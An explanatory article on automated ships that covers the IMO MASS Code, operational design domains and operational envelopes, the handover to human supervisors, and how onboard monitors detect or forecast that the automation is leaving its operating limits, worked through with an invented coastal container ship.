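# Operating limits and human supervision of automated ships: detecting when the automation is out of its depth, and when a supervisor can no longer help

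## Automated ships, their human supervisors and the limits of the automation

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), or automated ship, is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The term can cover a fully crewed container ship whose computers steer it around other traffic for part of the voyage, as well as a small survey vessel with nobody aboard. The first worldwide set of rules for such ships is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for the safety of shipping. Under the code, the term applies only where autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, so better automation alone does not make a ship a MASS.

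Nearly all of these ships depend on a supervisor, a person who watches the automation or answers its alarms and takes over when needed. The supervisor may be on board or in a remote operations centre (ROC), a site off the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions.

Taking over requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting how it will develop. An officer who has been on the bridge for the past hour normally has this awareness already, but someone interrupted by an alarm during other work has to build it from scratch while the ship keeps moving.

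### Ways of running a ship

On a conventional ship, officers keep watch on the bridge around the clock and use automation as an aid. A periodically unattended bridge is one step away from this. The crew stays on board, but for some hours nobody keeps watch. *Learning to Swim*, by Ugé and Hochgeschurz, describes one such project, B ZERO, which aims for a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours at a stretch.

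Under remote control, people ashore run the ship. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, gives the example of Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, distinguish direct from indirect remote control. In the direct form, the operator handles the ship's systems and the automation does not intervene. In the indirect form, the operator sends a new plan, such as a changed route, and the automation carries it out. The operator then does not have to steer by hand over a radio link, but still has to understand the traffic well enough to choose a good route.

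The last arrangement is supervised automation, in which the software chooses course and speed and a person on board or ashore is ready to intervene.

A ship can pass through several of these arrangements in one voyage. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) mentions a ship whose bridge is empty at night in good weather and fully manned in port. The arrangement can also differ between functions at the same moment. For example, a ship may have automated navigation and a human engineer. The MASS Code allows for this because it applies to each autonomous or remote function separately, even when a crew aboard does everything else (DNV, *IMO MSC 111*, 2026). DNV is a classification society, a body that inspects and certifies ships. A description of a ship's supervision therefore has to specify which function is supervised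 and during which part of the voyage.

### Where the automation stops

Engineers build automation for a particular range of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from cars, and the standard reference is J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation published by SAE, the American society of automotive engineers. A car's motorway function might have an ODD of dry, divided roads in daylight. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the car drives safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do that by handing control to the driver or by entering a "minimum risk condition", such as a controlled stop.

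Ship researchers first adopted the term ODD from the car industry unchanged, then found it too narrow because an ODD leaves out what the human is supposed to do. Rødseth and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF therefore proposed the operational envelope (OE), which covers the whole ship and includes the division of tasks between people and automation. In the MASS Code, each automated system or function has its own ODD, and the ship has an OE that contains all of these ODDs.

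A system on a ship can be outside its ODD while the ship is still inside its OE. Suppose that cameras which recognise small boats stop working properly in fog. The camera system is then outside its ODD, but the ship may still be inside its OE if the radar is good enough and the OE provides for a person to keep a lookout in fog. A ship's limits therefore depend partly on what its people can do, and a mistaken belief about what they can do puts those limits in the wrong place.

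### Why designers keep a human supervisor

Most designers of automated ships do not plan to remove the human supervisor, whereas many car makers want to remove the driver altogether. Rødseth and colleagues attribute this difference to three features of shipping.

A large ship costs far more than a car and can do far more damage, so paying people in an ROC to watch it and step in makes economic sense. Most merchant ships also move slowly and have more room to manoeuvre than a car does, which gives an operator a better chance of understanding a situation before having to act. Software can model shoals, weather and visibility, but it generally can't know what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated encounter. It can predict the most likely move, but relying on that prediction may still be too risky. Rødseth and colleagues think that rules better suited to automation, or new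 ways for ships to exchange information, might eventually ease this problem.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth add that having a human available makes the automation much easier to build, because it doesn't have to handle every situation the ship can get into. They suggest that this may even make autonomous ships more likely than autonomous cars, at least in mixed traffic.

These are good reasons to want a supervisor, but they are weaker evidence that the supervisor will be able to help. Only the argument about speed and space bears directly on whether the supervisor can help, and it is a generalisation about most merchant ships. In a harbour approach or a narrow strait, there is no spare room, and there are more mariners whose actions must be predicted.

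An expensive ship justifies a supervisor, but owners want automation partly to save on crew, and a supervisor for every ship saves little. Krogness quotes Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF, who says that ships need to become more independent "so that one crew can oversee multiple vessels". In the system Krogness describes, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship runs into trouble, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of the work. This design saves labour, but it means that the crew knows little about a ship's situation when trouble starts and detailed knowledge is needed.

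The industry seems to have settled on supervision for now. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees the focus moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised and remotely supported operations.

### Automated ships in service in 2026

The container ship Genbu is probably the best example of a large automated ship in ordinary trade. It is 134.9 metres long, carries about 700 standard containers, and sails between Kobe and Tokyo via Osaka, Nagoya, Shimizu and Yokohama. According to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), the classification society ClassNK certified the ship on 26 January 2026, it passed the Japanese transport ministry's inspection on 28 January, and it entered regular service on 30 January. The foundation funds the programme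 behind the ship, MEGURI2040, which aims for half of Japan's domestic shipping to use autonomous navigation by 2040.

Genbu's automation navigates, plans routes around other vessels, and can berth and unberth the ship. The foundation rates it as equivalent to "Level 4" on SAE's scale for cars, which means fully automated operation in a designated area, under certain conditions, without human intervention.

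People still watch the ship from two shore centres, which the project calls Fleet Operation Centers. One is fixed in Nishinomiya, and the other is in a trailer that can move along the coast. According to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, a report on Nippon.com, the centres monitor the project's four ships by satellite, and when a centre sends a new route, the ship changes course while under way. This is indirect remote control in Fjørtoft and Rødseth's sense. On 27 March 2026, the Nishinomiya centre simultaneously supported Genbu, which was docking in Tokyo, and a passenger ferry in the Seto Inland Sea.

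The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls operations like these "crewless". The word seems to describe the navigation system, since the foundation's January announcement states that Genbu is meant to reduce crews' workload. Neither announcement gives a figure for how much of a voyage the automation steers, and it may steer less than the certificate permits. When the ferry Olympia Dream Seto began service, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) reported that the ferry's operator aimed to make full use of the automation once the crew knew the system better.

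Another cargo ship in the project, the Hokuren Maru No. 2, has a harder route. Its round trip between Hitachi and Kushiro in northern Japan is about 1,600 kilometres, through waters with many fishing boats and possible fog. Such conditions push automation towards the edge of its ODD.

In Norway, the electric cargo ship Marit is built to cross the Oslofjord without crew. Krogness reports that in July 2026, while awaiting final approval, it still had two people aboard who could take control. In 2024 Kongsberg, the technology company behind the ROC in Horten, described one operator there with three ships to oversee: Marit, its sister Therese and the container ship Yara Birkeland. Yara, which owns Yara Birkeland, reported the same year that a crew of three remained aboard to supervise the ship for regulatory reasons.

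If a voyage on one of these ships goes well with people on the bridge and more people ashore, it is evidence about the automation, and about how the automation and both groups perform together. It is little evidence of what a supervisor ashore could manage alone.

### The legal position

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its 111th session in May 2026. The non-mandatory Code took effect on 1 July and covers cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) puts the threshold at 500 gross tonnage, though the committee invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. It does not cover passenger ferries such as Olympia Dream Seto. Japan had already approved all four of its ships under national standards by the end of March.

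IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the timetable for a binding version of the Code: work in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, in an "experience-building phase", governments will submit data from ships that use the present Code, and IMO will look for places where the evidence calls for changes. DNV reports that the binding code doesn't have to wait for this phase to finish, and that the committee recognised it may need to revisit the 2032 date.

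The framework for collecting this experience did not yet exist in early December 2026. It is on the programme of the committee's next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

Under the Code, every automated ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene, though the master need not be on board. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the automation. Before they take over, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness, but the provision does not specify how many minutes are "ample".

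Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in calling a function autonomous because it runs without human intervention while requiring humans to oversee and control it, and asks whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice. I think a modest reading of "autonomous" removes most of the contradiction. The adopted text ties the word to "specified conditions", so software can run a function alone inside those conditions while a person remains responsible for what happens at their limits. In practice, though, a person who isn't steering, and may not be watching, still has to be ready at any time.

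### An example ship

The example here is an invented small container carrier on a Norwegian coastal route. Its voyage resembles the one from Orkanger to Trondheim that Rødseth and colleagues divide into ten legs and port operations. The automation navigates by itself in sheltered water when waves are below two metres and traffic is light. A human is in charge in port and in dense traffic. Two crew members live aboard to look after the machinery and the mooring lines, but they keep no watch under way. The supervisor sits in a remote operations centre (ROC) and is responsible for this ship and two others.

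One evening the ship is halfway along a sheltered leg when a group of fishing boats, too many for the automation to handle, comes out from behind an island. An alarm sounds in the ROC. The supervisor has spent the last 15 minutes helping another of the three ships into its berth, and the two people aboard the first ship are asleep.

This ship has nominally been under supervision all evening. Whether the supervisor can help now depends on how early the automation detected that it couldn't handle the traffic, how long it can keep the ship safe in the meantime, and how long the supervisor needs to leave the other ship, understand this one's situation and act. If the supervisor needs more time than the automation can provide, even a competent supervisor can't do the job.

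## How the operating limits of an automated ship are defined

Designers of an automated ship describe the conditions in which its automation can work, using a form of description that shipping took from the car industry. They have to make many decisions, such as how many fishing boats are too many. The alarm in the example ship's remote operations centre could not sound until they had set that limit.

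### The car industry's ODD

Under SAE's J3016, the conditions in a car's ODD include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. According to *Creation of an Operational Design Document for the Autonomous Shipping Industry* (Huseynzade, 2023), developers generally sort these conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed things such as the type of road, environmental conditions cover weather and light, and dynamic elements cover the vehicle and whatever else moves. Huseynzade's sample ODD describes a two-lane highway with a speed limit of 80 miles per hour, at rush hour in cloudy weather, with moderate visibility and no animals or pedestrians.

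The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sets a common vocabulary and format for describing an operational design domain (ODD). *PAS 1883* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, gives developers practical guidance on using it. ISO 34503 is mainly for cars that drive themselves only in some conditions, since a car that could drive anywhere would have an unlimited ODD.

The sample ODD does not mention what a driver has to do, and this omission led Rødseth and colleagues to propose the OE. J3016 does cover the driver, but in a separate scale of automation levels, and a driving feature keeps the same level wherever it works. On a ship, the division of work can change with the traffic or the weather, so the description of the conditions has to include it.

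They also wanted a new description general enough to stay valid when the ship moved to another area. They compared the approval guidelines of the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies, and found that all but one required the ship's geographic area as part of the basis for approval. An owner who moved the ship to another coast, or sold it, might therefore have to repeat much of the approval process.

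### The operational envelope, step by step

A ship's state is the values, at one moment, of everything that matters to its operation. For the example ship, one state might be waves of 1.2 metres, three other vessels within six nautical miles, daylight, and both radars working. The waves, traffic and light are external conditions, while the radars are an internal one. The state space, written O, is the set of all states the designers intend the ship to handle. It also includes constraints such as "daylight only", which no control system uses for steering.

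Nobody could list all these states one by one, so the designers build O up from the work the ship has to do. They describe this work as a number of use cases, a term from the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a standard notation for designing software. Each use case has its own set of states, U, and O is all of these sets put together:

O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ

Rødseth and colleagues count 20 legs and port operations on the route from Orkanger to Trondheim and back. Many of these, such as the sheltered legs, make similar demands on the automation, so they can be grouped into six use cases. Each use case has variables such as water depth under the keel, traffic density or cargo volume, and some have fixed constraints, such as a maximum wave height of two metres.

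The envelope also needs a function mapping, which records who does what. The designer takes one function at a time, divides O into regions, and assigns the function in each region to the automation, to people or to both. If M(j,k) stands for region k of function j, the regions have to satisfy two requirements:

O = M(j,1) ∪ M(j,2) ∪ … for every function j

M(j,k) ∩ M(j,l) = ∅ whenever k and l differ

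The first formula means that the regions cover every state in O, and the second means that no two regions overlap, so exactly one arrangement applies to each function in every state.

Designers can easily violate these requirements by accident. Suppose the example ship's designers let the automation navigate with up to five vessels nearby and put the supervisor in charge when there are ten or more. Nobody is then responsible when there are seven. If they instead let the automation navigate with up to eight vessels nearby and put the supervisor in charge from six, both are responsible when there are seven, and each may leave the next manoeuvre to the other.

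(The paper's own formula for the second requirement is weaker than its text. As printed, it only rules out a state that lies in all of a function's regions at once, so two regions out of four could still overlap. The text makes it clear that the regions should be separate from each other, as in the version above.)

In the Orkanger example, three functions need eight regions in total. One region covers energy production in all six use cases. Cargo handling is inactive for part of the voyage, and the designer has to record that too. For navigation, the sheltered transit use case is split into two regions, because the automation navigates in normal traffic and the operator navigates in dense traffic. The dense-traffic region also covers navigation in port, since Rødseth and colleagues assume that the operator does the same job in both cases.

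The 20 operations therefore become six use cases and eight mappings, which an approving authority can realistically check. The check covers who is responsible, but not whether that person can do the job. On the evening when the fishing boats appear, the example ship's envelope assigns dense traffic to the supervisor, so the mapping is complete even though the supervisor is busy berthing another ship. Rødseth and colleagues address this separately by giving each function a response time. A designer could also make the supervisor's availability one of the internal variables. "Dense traffic with the supervisor engaged elsewhere" would then be a separate state, and someone would have to decide in advance what the ship does in it.

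The mapping also assumes that designers know what the automation can handle. An earlier version of the envelope, by Fjørtoft and Rødseth, allowed for uncertainty about this. It had one region for the automation, one for the operator, and a third where the automation may find a safe solution but a person has to intervene if it doesn't. They expected this third region to be typical of systems that use artificial intelligence, because developers may not know whether every case has a workable solution. The later formulas have no separate place for such cases, and the cautious choice is to assign them to a person who is already close to the controls.

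### Approving a new route

With the envelope in this form, Rødseth and colleagues can replace much of a new approval with a comparison. Suppose that the owner of the example ship wants to move it to another fjord. The designers break the new voyage down into use cases and check whether each one fits inside a use case that the authority has already approved. If V stands for the states of a new use case and U for those of an old one, the test is:

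for every V there is a U such that V ⊆ U

If every state on the new route belongs to the old envelope, a verified arrangement already exists for each one. In practice, designers check this by comparing the range of each variable. If the approved use case allows waves of up to two metres and the new fjord never has waves above 1.5 metres, the new route passes on wave height.

The test can reject a route that is already covered. If a new leg falls partly within one approved use case and partly within another, it fits inside neither, although the old envelope contains all of its states. Splitting the leg in two solves this.

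A more serious problem is that the test can accept a route it should reject, because it compares only the variables the original designers thought of. Suppose the new fjord is popular with kayakers and the old one had none. If nobody included kayaks in the envelope, all the ranges match and the ship passes. This is an argument for keeping some of the geography that Rødseth and colleagues want to remove from approvals. If an approval names the fjord, people who know it will mention the kayaks even if the list of variables omits them.

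Car safety engineers are also concerned that the conditions a vehicle works in may differ from those its designers intended. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore proposes that developers describe a "target operating domain" alongside the intended operational design domain (ODD). The target operating domain covers where the vehicle will actually work, including the specific location.

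### What the MASS Code requires

IMO agreed on "Operational Envelope" (OE) as a working term in June 2023, according to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026). The MASS Code's final definition of the OE is the "description of the MASS's operational capabilities and limitations". IACS proposed nearly the same wording in *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), which it said would simplify the existing text. The definition does not mention people, who appear only in the Code's list of what an OE should contain.

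The Code defines an ODD as "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". This range includes internal events, such as a component failure, as well as geography and other external factors, so a ship's ODD is already broader than Huseynzade's highway example. The Code's lists of contents for the two documents compare as follows.

| Subject | ODD of one system or function | OE of the whole ship |
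| --- | --- | --- |
| Surroundings | Geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed, wave heights and similar conditions | Area of operation, including radio coverage and traffic; environmental limits |
| Failures | Reasonably foreseeable malfunctions and the degraded states they lead to | All reasonably foreseeable degraded states |
| People | Extent of human interaction | Division of functions and tasks between people and systems |
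| Use | What the system must satisfy before anyone activates it | Functions, states and use cases; limits for each mode of operation during a voyage |
| Anything else | No general clause | Any other factor with a significant impact |

The Code's scheme is close to that of Rødseth and colleagues, who start with the whole ship and divide its states among people and automation, one function at a time. The Code instead starts with the ODDs of single functions, which the designers base on a risk assessment. A function's ODD corresponds roughly to the regions in which the function mapping assigns work to the automation.

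The Code includes the function mapping as a form in the record that comes with a ship's safety certificate. For every voyage phase, function and mode of operation, the form lists who or what performs the function, who supervises it, and where they are. Gaps are easier to find because they show up as empty cells. But the Code has no equivalent of the two requirements on the regions. The limits of wind, waves and traffic go into a separate table of the record, and the Code doesn't require an inspector to check that the modes of operation together cover every combination of these limits exactly once.

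The Code also includes the area of operations in the OE. If a change in operation alters the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes the ship and its use, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The flag state's administration may decide how extensive this reassessment needs to be. An owner could use the subset test to argue for a short reassessment, but not to avoid one. The same provision applies to changes ashore. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre approved to control one ship. Adding a second ship may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

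The relationship between the ODD and the OE was still unsettled while governments were negotiating this text. WMG, University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2024) listed agreement on it among the group's tasks for the following year, along with work on a standard taxonomy for maritime ODDs.

In 2025 the classification society Lloyd's Register, working with the same Warwick group, published a refined framework for the OE. It extends the ODD to include the configurations of the ship's systems, the transitions between states, and the allocation of tasks between people and automation. The configurations and task allocation resemble the internal states and function mapping of Rødseth and colleagues. The emphasis on transitions is probably the most useful part, because a set of states can show that the automation navigates with five vessels nearby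 and a person does so with six, but not what happens during the handover. Rødseth and colleagues show the handover in a separate diagram, in which the automation keeps control while it waits for the operator.

Lloyd's Register has also presented a six-stage method for testing autonomous ships based on ODDs and OEs, according to MarineLink's *UK-Korea Workshop Focuses on Regulatory Readiness for Autonomous Shipping*.

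### The B ZERO limits

These frameworks give few numbers. The best published example with numbers is the preliminary ODD that Ugé and Hochgeschurz drafted in 2021 for the B ZERO project's eight-hour watch-free bridge. They collected possible factors from the literature, sent a questionnaire to six project partners, four of whom had nautical experience, and settled on a first version in two online workshops. This version has 15 factors, ranging from the ship's rolling to steering gear failure.

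The response depends on which limit the ship reaches. When the wind reaches Beaufort 8, the officer has to take over the watch at once. When visibility falls to three nautical miles or less, the officer comes to the bridge, assesses the situation and decides whether the automation may continue. A situation can therefore be inside the ODD, outside it, or unclear until the officer has assessed it. This is more realistic than a single sharp boundary, but it relies on having an officer a short walk from the bridge.

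Some conditions are hard to measure at sea, so the project has a person mark the affected parts of the route as unsuitable for autonomous operation during planning instead. These include shallow water, areas with a vessel traffic service (a shore station that monitors and advises ships) and places where bad weather is likely. The automation hands over the watch before the ship reaches them.

Five of the 15 factors still had no figure when the paper appeared, including the ship's speed, its distance from the planned track and, most importantly, "heavy traffic". The master and selected officers can also adjust many of the limits, because some, such as the critical roll period, depend on the ship and its crew. This is sensible seamanship, but it weakens the ODD as a basis for approval, since a master who relaxes a limit may take the ship into conditions that nobody has tested. Ugé and Hochgeschurz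 acknowledge that this freedom leaves room for human error. They also think their ODD still reflects human abilities more than the automation's, and expect testing to change that.

### An ODD for the example ship

The next table compares some of these limits with a short ODD for the example ship's navigation in sheltered water. The ship's figures are invented, except for the wave limit, which comes from the Orkanger example. Each entry is a condition in which the automation needs a person.

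| Factor | B ZERO draft | Example ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | Beaufort 8 or more | Beaufort 7 or more |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | 2 nautical miles or less |
| Sea | Roll of 10° or more, or pitch of 25° or more | Waves of 2 metres or more |
| Water under the keel | 50 metres or less | 10 metres or less |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", not yet defined | More than 5 vessels within 6 nautical miles |
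| Close encounter | Passing distance of 1.5 nautical miles or less, at most 12 or 15 minutes ahead | Passing distance of 0.5 nautical miles or less, at most 12 minutes ahead |
| Area | 12 minutes or less before an unsuitable area | 12 minutes or less before the end of a sheltered leg |
| Equipment | Failure of any of 12 systems, including radar, GPS and steering gear | The same, or loss of the link to the remote operations centre |

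The example ship has looser limits than B ZERO because a coastal ship often has less than 50 metres of water under it, and in a fjord other vessels regularly pass within 1.5 nautical miles. Under the B ZERO limits, the automation would call the supervisor for much of the voyage. The looser limits make the automation useful, but they leave less room for error.

This ODD works well on an ordinary afternoon, when the wind is Beaufort 4, the waves are half a metre high, visibility is eight nautical miles and three ships are in range. Every value is well inside its limit, so the automation may navigate.

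The evening with the fishing boats is a harder case. Suppose seven boats spend half an hour behind the island, well within six nautical miles of the ship. They exceed the traffic limit the whole time, but the island blocks the ship's radar, and small boats might not carry the transponders that larger ships use to broadcast their positions. The automation counts zero boats until they come out, and then the count jumps to seven without warning.

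The designers limited the number of boats within six nautical miles, but the ship can count only those it has detected, so the limit does not guarantee it time to respond. If the ship and a boat approach each other at 12 knots each, a boat six nautical miles away is 15 minutes from the ship, but one that comes out from behind an island one nautical mile ahead is only two and a half minutes away. The designers could correct this by excluding legs where islands hide much of the surrounding water, or by lowering the ship's speed there.

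In a third case, the wind is Beaufort 6, visibility is just over two nautical miles, the waves are 1.9 metres high and there are five vessels nearby. Each value is within its limit, but all of them are close to their limits at once, and the waves make small boats harder to pick out on radar just when the cameras are least effective. A table with one limit per row treats the conditions as independent. Designers don't have to do this, because the formal envelope is a set of states and can have any shape. They could allow five vessels in clear weather and only two when visibility falls below four nautical miles. This would make the document longer and add many more combinations to test.

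### What resists measurement

Wind is probably the easiest condition in the table to measure, because ships already carry instruments for it and the Beaufort scale has fixed boundaries.

Ugé and Hochgeschurz note that it isn't yet clear how the automation should measure visibility. An instrument on the mast measures the air around the ship, but the navigator needs to know about a fog bank three miles ahead. The international collision regulations (COLREGs) prescribe different conduct for ships that can see each other and for ships in restricted visibility. They define restricted visibility by its causes, such as fog or heavy rain, without giving a distance, so the designers have to choose one.

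Traffic density is easy to express as a number once somebody has chosen what to count. The MASS Code suggests a limit of "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" and leaves X to the applicant. Ugé and Hochgeschurz use the number of ships within 12 nautical miles, from fewer than five to more than 200, as a starting point for categories of traffic. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a circle with twice the radius has four times the area. The limit is also somewhat circular, because "heavy" traffic means traffic that the automation can't cope with, so nobody can set X until the system has been built and tested.

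A count of ships also doesn't reflect what they are doing. Five vessels at anchor are easier to deal with than two trawling across the fairway. The close-encounter limit is meant to account for this, but navigation systems normally calculate the passing distance by assuming that both ships will keep their course and speed, when the main uncertainty is whether they will.

Designers can't set a range for another mariner's intention, as they can for the other conditions in the ODD, because the ship has no instrument that measures it. They can only set limits on related conditions, such as distance, time and the type of vessel. The B ZERO draft may contain an example. The automation calls the officer 12 minutes before the closest approach when its own ship has to give way, and 15 minutes before when the other ship does. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that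 the officer needs extra time if the other ship does nothing.

"Good seamanship" is even harder to define. The COLREGs require that a ship's action to avoid collision show "due regard to the observance of good seamanship", and they don't excuse a mariner who neglects a precaution required by ordinary practice or the special circumstances. An experienced officer who sees a fishing boat turning slowly might guess that it has nets out and pass well clear of them, although no rule gives the distance. Courts and investigators often judge such conduct afterwards, when they know the circumstances.

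An operational design domain (ODD) can't include good seamanship, because an ODD describes the circumstances a ship operates in, and good seamanship is a standard for how to act in them. It fits better in a specification of behaviour, and WMG, University of Warwick lists a standard for specifying the behaviour of automated ships as a separate task from the ODD taxonomy. But if the automation can follow only the explicit rules, its ODD should exclude every situation in which following them isn't enough, and nobody knows how to write that as a limit.

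Car engineers also struggle with vague terms. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous wording in earlier definitions of the ODD for many misunderstandings, and proposes a precise mathematical model instead. The model prevents confusion about what an ODD is, but someone still has to set a numerical threshold for terms like "heavy traffic".

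### Whether an envelope can be complete

Rødseth and colleagues consider a complete set of use cases and functions critical for approval, but say that how to ensure completeness is still being researched. They expect a standard structure, with templates for voyage phases and ship processes, to help significantly.

Once designers have chosen the variables and their ranges, they can solve part of the problem by checking whether each state has exactly one arrangement for each function. For a handful of variables with simple limits, a computer can search for gaps and overlaps, such as the case of the seven vessels. If it finds none, the mapping is complete for the states the designers described.

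No such search can show that the description includes the right variables. If the description leaves out kayaks, the computer will not check any situation that involves them. Researchers have tried several ways to make such omissions less likely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) mentions a ship taxonomy by Nakashima and colleagues, who combine ODDs with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between a system's parts as well as in their failures. Huseynzade instead sorts recordings from ships' sensors by ODD category. A developer can then see which conditions the recordings lack, but only among the categories already in the taxonomy.

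Under the MASS Code, the OE should cover all "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states and any other factor with a significant impact, but applicants don't have to prove that it is complete. They can meet this standard by showing that they searched carefully, and the ship can still encounter something they missed. Fjørtoft and Rødseth accept this, and intend their fallback states partly for failures that nobody anticipated.

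Designers also have to decide whether an operational design domain (ODD) includes conditions it doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two options in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM for writing ODDs. Permissive mode includes every unmentioned condition, and restrictive mode excludes them all. The restrictive option seems clearly better for a ship. If the ODD doesn't mention kayaks, the approval doesn't extend to waters with kayaks in them, and an inspector can hold the owner to that. But the exclusion protects a kayaker only if the ship detects that something in the water is outside its ODD.

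## How a system detects that it is outside its limits

An ODD monitor checks, while the ship is under way, whether current or expected conditions lie inside the ODD. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, quote a 2024 draft of the MASS Code in which automated systems were expected to be able to make this check. Without a monitor, the automation keeps steering after wind, traffic or visibility has passed the ODD's limits.

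A monitor can compare measurements with the written limits, forecast how the measurements will change, and track faults in the ship's equipment. Some systems also use learned models, such as a neural network that finds boats in camera images. These systems need a way to detect inputs that differ from the model's training data.

### Checking the written limits

Shakeri treats the specification of an ODD as a list of statements, each of which compares one attribute with a permitted value. For the example ship, the list would include "waves below 2 metres" and "at most 5 vessels within 6 nautical miles". The specification is true only if every statement is true:

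Spec = S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and". Shakeri calls the values that the sensors measure at the present time and place the current operational domain (COD). The monitor then has a single test to carry out:

COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec is true for COD

With half-metre waves and three ships in range, every statement in the specification is true. If the waves rise to 2.1 metres, one statement becomes false. That makes the whole specification false, so the monitor reports an exit from the operating limits.

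A programmer can write this test in a few lines, and an inspector can read it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts this as an advantage, because engineers can verify and certify a monitor made of explicit rules.

Measurement is harder than the logic because sensors make errors. Suppose the example ship's wave sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. When the true wave height is 2.05 metres, the sensor still reads below the 2-metre limit about 31% of the time. If the designers set the alarm at 1.8 metres instead, it would go off for almost 98% of readings when the true height is 2 metres, but also for about 31% of readings in a permitted sea of 1.75 metres.

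Conditions can also hover around a limit, and a monitor that reacted to every reading would keep switching between alarm and all-clear. Shakeri does not specify how long a statement may stay false before the ship counts as outside its ODD. Engineers often reduce this switching by setting different limits for leaving and returning. For example, a ship might leave its ODD when waves reach 2 metres and re-enter it only after they have stayed below 1.7 metres for ten minutes.

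A rule check can't apply a limit to something the vehicle doesn't measure, such as smoke in Shakeri's example of a car without a smoke detector. The kayaks on the new fjord raise the same problem, because even a restrictive ODD contains no statement about kayaks for the monitor to evaluate.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports a flight test of this kind of monitor. A drone stood in for an air taxi and used a downward-facing camera to look for people, represented by puppets, on the landing site. The drone could fly at heights of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 15 metres per second. The person detector had tighter limits: a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, and higher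 speeds can blur the image.

At 60 metres, the drone is therefore within its own limits, but its person detector is outside its ODD. A ship's cameras could also need their own limits, for example on rolling, even if the hull can tolerate much more. Torens and colleagues based their limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. They also quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition of an ODD, which lets the permitted range of one parameter depend on the value of another. For example, the limit on traffic could be lower in poor visibility.

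### Forecasting an exit

If a monitor checks only current conditions, its alarm comes when the ship is already outside its ODD. To get an earlier warning, it has to forecast. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, give a general method for cars. At each moment t, the software estimates the probability that conditions will be outside the ODD k time steps later:

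Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ)

Here Gₜ₊ₖ stands for the values of the ODD variables k steps ahead, 𝒢 is the set of permitted values, and Dₜ is all the data up to now. The system issues a standard warning when the probability passes a lower threshold, and a critical warning when it passes a higher one:

standard warning if warn < Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ) ≤ crit

critical warning if Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ) > crit

The probability comes from a model of how the variables change. One of the simplest that Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest is a random walk with measurement noise:

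Gₜ = Fₜ + Vₜ

Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

F is the underlying value, which nobody observes directly, V is the measurement noise, and W is the random change in F from one step to the next. Under this model, the best forecast is that F will stay the same, but the uncertainty grows with each step ahead.

Suppose the example ship's best estimate of the wave height is 1.7 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The underlying height drifts by a random amount each minute, also with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Twelve minutes ahead, the variance of the forecast is

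0.05² + 12 × 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0425

which is a standard deviation of about 0.21 metres. The probability of a reading above the 2-metre limit is then about 7%. If the thresholds are 5% and 20%, the supervisor gets a standard warning. At 1.85 metres the probability would be about 23%, and the warning would be critical.

These figures depend heavily on the model. A random walk ignores any trend, such as a sea that has been building steadily by 2 centimetres a minute. Including that trend raises the central forecast for the 1.7-metre sea to 1.94 metres, and the probability of passing the limit from 7% to about 39%.

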